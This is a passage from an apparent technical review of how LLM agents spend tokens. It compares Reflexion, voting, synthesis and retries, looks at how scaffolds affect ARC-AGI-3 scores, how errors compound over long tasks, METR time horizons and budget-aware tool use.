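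Accuracy also depends heavily on how the final answer is chosen. Voting and synthesis both ran three attempts per problem on GSM8K, but voting scored 79.2% and synthesis 87.7%. Having a model read the attempts instead of counting their answers added about 2,500 tokens per problem, or 30,000 per extra correct answer. Revision read only one attempt and scored 85.9%, so the two additional attempts in synthesis added just 1.8 points, at roughly 510,000 tokens per extra correct answer.

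The large gain from revision seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that models made their GSM8K answers worse by reviewing them. One difference is that ReAct started at 75.7%, which left many mistakes to fix and is low for GSM8K, where GPT-4 scored 95.5% in 2023. Simhadri capped each output at 512 tokens, and model calls failed much more often on GSM8K (0.16 failures per problem) than on HotpotQA (0.01 per question). Some of the errors may have been cut-off or badly formatted answers, which a second call can fix without better reasoning.

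### How the answer key helped Reflexion

Reflexion had an advantage over voting, synthesis and revision because its scaffold checked the answer against the answer key after each trial and stopped if it was right. The other methods submitted their answers without this check. Simhadri acknowledges that checking against the key makes Reflexion's accuracy and token use look better than they would in deployment.

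The advantage is especially large on FEVER, which has only three possible labels. An agent that gets a retry knows its last label was wrong, so it could score 100% within three trials by trying each label in turn, without reading anything. Reflexion's 16.2-point gain therefore can't be credited to better checking of evidence alone. Its accuracy stayed at 78.4% because the agent often repeated a rejected label. In Simhadri's logs, 87% of failures among the quarter of claims that used the most tokens are marked as stuck on the same answer.

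A fairer test would give the answer key to another method too. Simhadri didn't run one, but the logs from one seed make a rough version possible. On HotpotQA, ReAct solved 179 of the 500 questions and voting solved 200, including 155 that both solved. An agent that ran both and used the key to pick the right answer would have solved 224, compared with 221 for Reflexion. At the average token counts in the first table, running both methods takes about 37,000 tokens per question, 20% fewer than Reflexion. So on HotpotQA, access to the key could account for all of Reflexion's lead.

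On FEVER, the same combination would have solved 387 claims, compared with 403 for Reflexion. But the FEVER logs are hard to reconcile with the main results. In the logs, revision, voting and synthesis each get 378 to 381 claims right, or about 76%. Their averages over three seeds are between 63% and 67%, and the seeds vary too little for one to reach 76%. If the logs are right, Reflexion's lead over these methods in that seed was between 4.4 and 5 points instead of 12 to 15. The paper also lists four claims that used many tokens as failures in one place and as successes in another.

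*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) gives three reasons why a higher score on a larger budget may not justify using that budget. A study may count a question as solved if any of several answers is right, although a user receives only one. It may use information that won't be available in deployment, such as an answer key. Or it may not count everything the method requires, such as training the model that picks the answer. The first two apply to Reflexion's scores here. Without the answer key, an agent would have to judge for itself when to stop, with the misses and false alarms described in the previous section.

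### Which questions used the tokens

Reflexion never solved 54% of the HotpotQA questions. If it had used all seven trials on each of these, then for every 100 questions in the full set, the unsolved ones would have taken 378 trials and the solved ones about 60. The unsolved questions would then account for more than four fifths of all trials.

The actual share was probably a little lower. In the seed with detailed logs, the agent averaged 3.18 trials per question, too few for every failure to have reached the cap. Some wrong answers ended the loop after one trial, perhaps because the model that checked answers against the key accepted wording that the final scoring rejected. If the 174 questions that both Reflexion and plain ReAct solved took one trial each, failed questions used at least two thirds of all trials, even if the other 47 successes took all seven.

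Similarly, the 30% of questions that used the most tokens accounted for at least about two thirds of all tokens but only 11% of the correct answers. The 30% that used the fewest accounted for nearly half of the correct answers and at most 6% of the tokens.

Each Reflexion trial also used more tokens than an ordinary attempt, averaging about 15,000 compared with 9,162 for ReAct. Retries happen on the harder questions, where the agent tends to use all seven steps, and each trial adds a critique and the earlier plans. The simple formula therefore underestimates token use, because it assumes that every task has the same chance of success and that every trial uses the same number of tokens.

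Many of the 125 HotpotQA questions on which Reflexion used the most tokens were hard, and ReAct solved only 1.6% of them. But at least one other method solved each of the ten failures on which Reflexion used the most tokens, between 158,000 and 197,000 each. Voting also solved 12 questions that no other method did, compared with 11 for Reflexion.

A likely reason is that the retries weren't varied enough. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token. Simhadri set it to 0.7 for voting and synthesis attempts, but to zero for single attempts and apparently for Reflexion's trials too. That would leave the written plan as almost the only thing that could make a retry different. In two thirds of the failures among the 125 most expensive HotpotQA questions, the agent got stuck on one answer. Retries with both a lesson and some randomness might have done better, but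 Simhadri didn't test that in this experiment.

### Simple retries on HumanEval

The doubt about whether reflection beats simpler uses of the same tokens goes back to 2024. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, which appeared in a journal the following year, reran three well-known programming agents on HumanEval. One was Reflexion, another was the tree search method LATS, and the third was LDB, which debugs a program by examining how it runs. They compared these agents with three very simple procedures:

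- Retry: if the program fails the example tests supplied with the problem, ask the same model again, up to five times.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts.
- Escalation: start with a small model, Llama 3 8B, and move to a stronger one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

None of these methods has the model write a lesson. Even the plain retry at temperature zero can work, because the models' output still varies slightly between calls.

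Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents, with no significant difference over five runs. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. Escalation cost less than half as much as LDB with GPT-3.5 and was more accurate. The developers of the three agents hadn't reported cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared an agent with any of these procedures on HumanEval.

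"AI Agents That Matter" concludes that it was still unclear whether planning, reflection and debugging help with writing code. Accuracy alone couldn't settle the question, because retries also raise accuracy whenever a test can recognise a right answer. For example, AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, went from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

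It was easy for retries to do well on HumanEval, because its problems are short, GPT-4 solved most of them at the first attempt, and the tests caught many of the remaining mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues say that reflection might help more on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. Reflection did do better than restarting without lessons in two comparisons covered earlier, the 2023 household tasks and *DecompGym*, where the reflecting agent could read the judge's objections. Reflection seems to help most when the feedback contains something the model can act on, and a failed HumanEval test often gives little information about the cause.

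Escalation, which means trying a small model first and passing the tasks it fails to a large one, can lower the average cost per task. Suppose the small model costs c per attempt and solves a share q of the tasks, and the large model costs C. Escalation then costs c + (1 − q)·C on average, which is less than C if c/C is below q. A small model at a twentieth of the price that solves 40% of the tasks would reduce the average cost to 0.65C. The saving depends on having a reliable test to identify which tasks to pass on.

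### Spending tokens before the agent runs

Retries use extra tokens on every failed task, whereas a prompt can be optimized once and reused. Kapoor and colleagues tested prompt optimization on HotpotQA with DSPy, a framework that automatically chooses worked examples and by default puts up to eight in every prompt. They ran an automated search for settings and examples that kept accuracy high with fewer tokens. The resulting agents found the right documents about as often as the default ones, but cost 53% less to run with GPT-3.5 and 41% less with Llama 3 70B. These savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks.

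In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) compared a similar approach with ReAct and Reflexion, using agents that controlled lights, heating and other devices in simulated and real homes. They tuned the prompts in advance on 441 solved tasks, then tested each model on 250 tasks in which a single request involved several devices, some of which could not be operated as asked. On these requests, ReAct and Reflexion offered little benefit over models prepared in advance. They were more promising after failures such as a power outage or a lost connection.

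That difference makes sense, because a request for several devices may need no information beyond the device list in the prompt, so a loop adds little. To recover from an outage, an agent has to find out what is still working. The evidence on failures is thin, however, because the set contained only 50 cases and the team used half of them for training.

### When the scaffold discards what the model worked out

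These comparisons mostly use models without built-in reasoning or with it turned off. With a current reasoning model, a scaffold such as an elaborate retry loop can still have a very large effect. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how efficiently the agent uses actions compared with people, not just on the share of games it completes.

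According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, got this score by testing the Astra version with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes a score of 70.3% for the same version with the standard scaffold.

The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions. When the record gets too long, it condenses the earlier part, a process called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for the previous version, from September, at each level of reasoning effort. With costs rounded to the nearest $1,000, they were:

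| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapted scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

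At maximum effort, the adapted scaffold raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. On game runs that the model solved with both scaffolds, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.7 times as fast. In Simhadri's comparison, by contrast, every method used more tokens than ReAct.

With the adapted scaffold, raising the reasoning effort from none to the maximum also lowered the total cost by 26%, presumably because the model wasted fewer actions, but it hardly changed the score. With the standard scaffold, more effort raised the score considerably, but even at the maximum the model scored far lower than it did on the adapted scaffold with effort set to none. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve when effort is set to none, so keeping a fuller record of the game must have helped too.

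OpenAI had found the cause in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. Preserving the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, since it recommends its own programming interface as the remedy, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction when it tested GPT-6.

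The notes in the standard scaffold work somewhat like Reflexion's lessons, because the model has to write down whatever it will need later. GPT-6 Astra became skilled at this, and ARC Prize found that it invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and the next moves, such as which of several coloured arms to extend and how far. But its notes still left out enough that it lost more than a third of the available score.

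Some tasks need less of the old reasoning than others. Cheng and colleagues' agent could skip most of it on WebShop, presumably because a shopping agent can usually see the product and the request in its record. An agent playing an unfamiliar game, by contrast, has to remember rules it inferred from dozens of moves.

The gap between the two scaffolds was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra's best scores and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The smaller gap doesn't show that scaffolds are becoming less important, because the adapted score was already almost 100% and only the standard score had much room to rise. ARC Prize now reports both because the standard scaffold compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A developer choosing how to spend tokens needs the adapted score, and should make sure the agent keeps its useful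 reasoning before spending tokens on retries.

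## How reliability changes as tasks get longer

An agent that loses its reasoning between steps makes avoidable mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one it can't undo. The simplest model assumes that each step fails independently with probability ε and that any failure ruins the task, so the chance of completing T steps is (1 − ε)^T. With an error rate of 1%, an agent completes about 61% of 50-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks. In this model, completing a 200-step task once is exactly as likely as completing a 50-step task in all four of four attempts, which is the probability pass^4 measures.

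Long tasks also use far more tokens per correct answer, because the tokens an agent reads grow roughly with the square of the number of steps while its success rate falls. The agent in the earlier 50-step example reads 1.94 million tokens per attempt. At a 1% error rate per step, that is 3.2 million per correct answer if failed attempts run to the end. At 200 steps, it reads 30 million per attempt and 226 million per correct answer, about 70 times as many per correct answer as at 50 steps.

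By the same arithmetic, accuracy at each step matters more on long tasks. Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on a ten-step task, and from 13% to 37% on a 200-step task. With a check that halved the error rate, an agent could use about 2.7 times as many tokens on the 200-step task without using more tokens per correct answer, but only about 5% more on the ten-step task.

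Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which success drops to a chosen rate s:

T = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε).

With 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps. With 99.5%, it takes 138 steps, and with 99.9%, 693. A test made of short tasks would show the improvement from 99% to 99.5% as half a percentage point, although it doubles the length of task the agent can handle. Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

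### Repairing an error or persisting in it

Agents can often repair their mistakes, so they succeed more often than the model predicts. In the ReAct example, the agent followed an ambiguous search for "High Plains" with a more specific one. If an agent repairs a share c of its errors, only a fraction ε(1 − c) of its steps leave an error unrepaired. At a 1% error rate over 200 steps, repairing half of the errors raises the success rate from 13% to 37%, and repairing 90% raises it to 82%. These figures ignore the extra steps that repairs take.

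Persisting in an error has the opposite effect. An agent that has misread a result may base its next ten actions on that mistake, as the ALFWorld agent did when it kept trying to use a lamp that wasn't there. Persistence lowers success only because it keeps the agent from correcting the error. If any single error made the task fail, the errors after the first would make no difference.

For a given average error rate, more runs can finish without errors when the errors are clustered. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, a 1% error rate produces about 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 37 runs have none. If they come in groups of five, with each group in a different run, 80 runs have none.

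### Models that follow their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model gets one word and has to add its number to a running total.

The team first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn. So accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

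That could happen because the context gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate the two causes, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect, so length alone reduced their accuracy only slightly. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

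Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text so far, and a wrong total is a likely continuation of a list of wrong totals. Using larger models didn't remove the effect.

Thinking did remove it, at least for the Qwen3 models tested. In thinking mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training to reason may have made the models more likely to produce a correct answer than just a likely continuation. The scaffold also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn.

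Deleting old reasoning harmed performance on ARC-AGI-3 but not here, probably because continuing the sum requires little from the record beyond the last total.

The team tried other remedies on models that weren't writing out their reasoning. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped a lot, for the same reason that old reasoning could be dropped. Telling Gemma3 models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Voting among several answers at each turn helped only marginally, with as many tokens as written reasoning would have used.

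Finally, the team gave models many words at once and measured the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. In the compounding model, these three results correspond to one error in about 540, 1,900 and 9,800 steps, respectively.

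Adding numbers is much simpler than most of what agents do, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from real agent tests. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop case, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates are rough because the team searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes and couldn't vary the history to test the cause. They still suggest why clearing a failed attempt from the context, as Reflexion does, can help the next one.

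### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

Khanal and colleagues measured how task length affects complete agents. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long each would take a person. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in a ReAct loop and three times with a note-taking scaffold. After removing duplicates, they had 23,392 attempts.

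With ReAct, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, but it was 52.1% on tasks of over two hours. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The last column shows the compounding model's prediction for tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, using Khanal and colleagues' assumption that these take four times as many steps as the shortest tasks.

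| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Predicted, 30–120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 59.6 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7 | 52.5 | 62.6 | 55.6 | 29.5 |
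| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 | 33.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 0.4 |

A model's score on short tasks poorly predicted its score on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks but came fourth on the longest.

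The type of work mattered even more. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. The average partial score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. It fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

A person's working time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because models read much faster than people. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. If each step has a 1% chance of error, an agent completes six steps without error 94% of the time and 20 steps 82% of the time.

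### Whether success falls faster than the simple model predicts

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than the compounding model predicts, and they attribute this to agents persisting in their errors. Their table doesn't show a faster fall as a general rule. On tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and Mistral Small's success rate was more than twice the prediction. GLM-4.5 Air fell short by two points. Qwen3 30B, one of their two examples, fell short by 11 points, but its prediction is an uncertain success rate raised to the fourth power and could be off by about 15 points.

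The claim fits tasks of 5 to 30 minutes better. Assuming these take twice as many steps as the shortest tasks, six of the ten models did worse than predicted, though GLM only by a fraction of a point. Mistral Nemo, the team's other example, solved 12.1% instead of the predicted 28.6%. On longer tasks, success mostly levelled off. Assuming the longest tasks took eight times as many steps as the shortest, every model beat the prediction on them. Nobody measured these step ratios, so the test is rough and could err for or against the claim.

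Even if every step is independent, average success rates over tasks of mixed difficulty should fall more slowly than the model predicts, because an agent keeps succeeding on the easy tasks however long they are. GPT-4o similarly kept succeeding on the easy τ-bench tasks in repeated attempts.

The team's other evidence for persistence is that agents failed earlier on long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part in 1% of its attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of its attempts at the longest. But an agent that fails this early has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longest tasks may be harder from the start.

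The test conditions also held some agents back. The scaffold stopped an attempt after 120,000 input tokens. If that limit covers everything the model reads over the whole attempt, the agent in the 50-step example would reach it at step 12. Khanal and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they disabled thinking for the two Qwen3 models, although thinking had prevented self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' tests of the same family. The results therefore describe cheap agents under a tight token limit better than what agents can do on long tasks.

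### Notes and smaller pieces

The second scaffold in the study let the agent save notes, which then appeared in its prompt at every step. On tasks of over 30 minutes, six of the ten models did worse with this scaffold and four scored about the same. Kimi K2.5 had the largest drop in partial score, from 0.85 to 0.71.

Khanal and colleagues suggest that writing notes used up steps and that the growing list used up context. The token limit would make both more harmful. The notes also mostly repeated text the agent already had, because the full record was still in the context. The result is evidence against adding notes to a complete record. It doesn't show that notes are useless after a scaffold has trimmed the record, or that lessons from earlier tasks can't help.

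Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on short ones. But the agent has to complete every piece, so if a task splits into four independent pieces, its chance of success is 0.929^4, or 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% it achieves without splitting.

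Splitting a task into pieces helps if something can check each piece. With a perfect check and one independent retry per piece, each piece succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole task succeeds 98% of the time. The agent repeats only the piece that failed, which also saves the tokens needed to redo the whole task.

The study's measure of agents losing control is less convincing. It counts a "meltdown" when the mix of tools in a five-call window becomes too varied, which amounts to using at least four different tools. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate, 19% on the longest tasks. But an agent could trigger the measure while working sensibly, by searching, reading a page, running a command and writing a file. The measure would also miss an agent that kept repeating one command.

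### An hour and a half at a computer

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 tasks that an agent has to carry out on a simulated desktop with office software, email, banking and other services. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it took one action at a time, compared with about 30 steps in the original.

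In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds receipts in an inbox, matches them to bank charges and takes employee details from an old report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent should ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting. The scoring checks an average of 27 details per task, and the main measure gives no credit for incomplete work.

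The table shows selected results from mid-2026, with a limit of 500 steps. MiniMax M3 took one action per step, and the others could take several. The last column is the cost divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Completed | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72.40 | $351 |
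| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,100 | $25.50 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 70,800 | $2.40 | $52 |

Each further percentage point took many more tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 2,900 output tokens per task for each point of its score. Opus 4.7 used 22,000 more per task for each point it gained over GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 used 31,000 more per task for each point it gained over Opus 4.7. Over 100 tasks, one point is one more task completed, so each additional task took 2.2 million more output tokens with Opus 4.7 than with GPT-5.5, and 3.1 million more with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7.

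The dollar costs rise less evenly, because the models have different prices and read different amounts. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 cost about $160 for each additional task completed, which is less than either model's average cost per completed task. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 cost about $1,600 for each additional task, but this figure is very uncertain because the two models differed by fewer than three tasks out of 108.

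These comparisons between models don't show how extra tokens would affect any one model. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. It averaged only 95 steps, so it usually stopped well before the limit. A higher limit doesn't help an agent that reports a task finished when it isn't.

Agents completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person over 163 minutes. But length can't be the whole explanation, because these two models also failed most of the shorter tasks, and only 11% of tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for agents.

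Some difficulties have little to do with the number of steps. In a booking task, a pop-up window kept moving, so when the agent clicked where its screenshot had shown the close button, the button was no longer there. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the approval rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget. The agents tended to keep following the rules they had first read.

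The agents also did little to repair their mistakes. In the benchmark's classification of their activity, recovery and repair made up less than 7% of the total for every model. In the compounding model, repairs make long tasks feasible, but an agent first has to notice that something is wrong.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months for six years. In the compounding model, an agent doubles its horizon by halving its error rate, so steady doubling requires ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

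Progress has since been faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the test tasks and few of them were very long. Several stronger models have come out since.

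*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

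An agent's 50% horizon also overstates the length of task it can complete reliably. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. A shorter one would be expected if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, because the agent would then fail some short tasks too. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon at 50% success would fall to a little over two hours at 80%.

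Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

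The trend in time horizons is more dependable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, giving Opus 4.6 a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

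Horizons from software tasks also don't carry over to other work. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model with the 12-hour horizon, yet it completed only a fifth of the desktop tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, most of which take a person less than two hours. Software tasks often come with tests that the agent can run as it works, but in the expense claim the agent gets no signal that it has entered the wrong account code.

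### Research tasks at OpenAI

Some of the most recent evidence comes from everyday work at an AI company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
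|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, and they grew proportionally more on the longer tasks. They also fell less with task length than the compounding model predicts. If a task that takes twice as long needs twice as many steps, the later success rate of 46% should fall to 0.46^2, or 21%, and the March rate of 23% should fall to 5%. The actual rates on the longer tasks were 35% and 13%.

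For unaided work, these results imply a 50% horizon of roughly three hours or less, much shorter than METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The two aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's figures are estimates based on the tasks its researchers chose to give the agents. Real assignments may also be less fully specified than test tasks.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An intervention can stop an agent from building hours of work on a wrong assumption, and it takes much less of a person's time than doing the task.

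The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. This 54-percentage-point gap is about five times the gap between shorter and longer tasks in October.

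## Deciding when to think, retry or stop

An agent should think longer, check its work or try again only while the expected gain exceeds the price. Suppose that one more step, check or trial raises the chance of success by Δp, that a success is worth V, and that the extra tokens and waiting cost c. The agent should continue while

Δp · V > c.

If wrong answers do harm, V includes the harm that a right answer avoids. Money already spent doesn't count, so an agent that has used $0.40 of a $0.50 attempt should compare the remaining $0.10 with its chance of success times V.

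The retry example in an earlier section had 100 tasks, of which the agent always solved 30, solved 20 half the time and never solved the other 50. Suppose each trial costs $0.50, a solved task is worth $15, and a perfect check stops the agent after a success. The value of each trial is then:

| Trial | Chance of success after earlier failures | Expected value | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
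| 1 | 40% | $6.00 | +$5.50 |
| 2 | 8.3% | $1.25 | +$0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5% | $0.68 | +$0.18 |
| 4 | 2.4% | $0.36 | −$0.14 |

A trial needs a 3.3% chance of success to break even, so the second is worth running but the fourth isn't. The chance falls because the agent can't solve most of the tasks that remain. The fourth trial would be worth running if a useful lesson raised its chance above 3.3%.

The rule can mislead if it is applied only one step ahead. Opening a file fixes nothing by itself, so the gain should be estimated for the whole sequence of steps it makes possible. A bigger difficulty is that Δp is unknown while the agent is working, so practical methods rely on substitutes, such as a model's rating of its progress, agreement between samples, or a failed test.

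### Showing the agent its budget

The simplest method tells the agent how much of its budget is left and leaves the estimate to the agent. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a display called Budget Tracker to a ReAct agent. The prompt starts with advice on using tools when the budget is high or low. After every tool result, the scaffold adds the number of calls used and remaining.

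Without the display, agents often stopped too early. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed 100 searches but made only 14 on average. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 increased its accuracy only from 10.5% to 12.6%. The display raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets.

The effect was much larger for a coding agent with a tight limit. The team ran Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

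| Budget display | Limit on tool calls | Solved | Average calls | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5¢ |
| No | 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.4¢ |
| No | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6¢ |
| Yes | 50 | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9¢ |
| Yes | 70 | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3¢ |

In these results, the 50-call limit was too low without the display and ended many runs that would have succeeded with a little more time. Raising it to 70 cost about 12 cents per additional solved task, compared with an average of 50 cents per solved task at the lower limit. Keeping the limit at 50 and adding the display cost only about 2 cents per additional solved task, presumably because the agent finished its fix before reaching the limit.

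On customer service tasks in a simulated shop, the display raised pass^4 from 26.3% to 36.0% with a limit of 50 calls. Some of that gain is probably due to chance, because pass^4 with the display was only 28.9% when the limit was 30, even though the agent averaged fewer than seven calls under either limit.

Liu and colleagues also built a larger system, BATS, in which the model checks each proposed answer against the question's requirements, then accepts it, continues, or abandons that line of search and starts another with a summary of what it learned. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS correctly answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, compared with 12.6% for ReAct under the same limits. But per question, it made 87 searches instead of 14 and cost $1.10 instead of 10 cents, which works out to about $8 extra for each additional correct answer.

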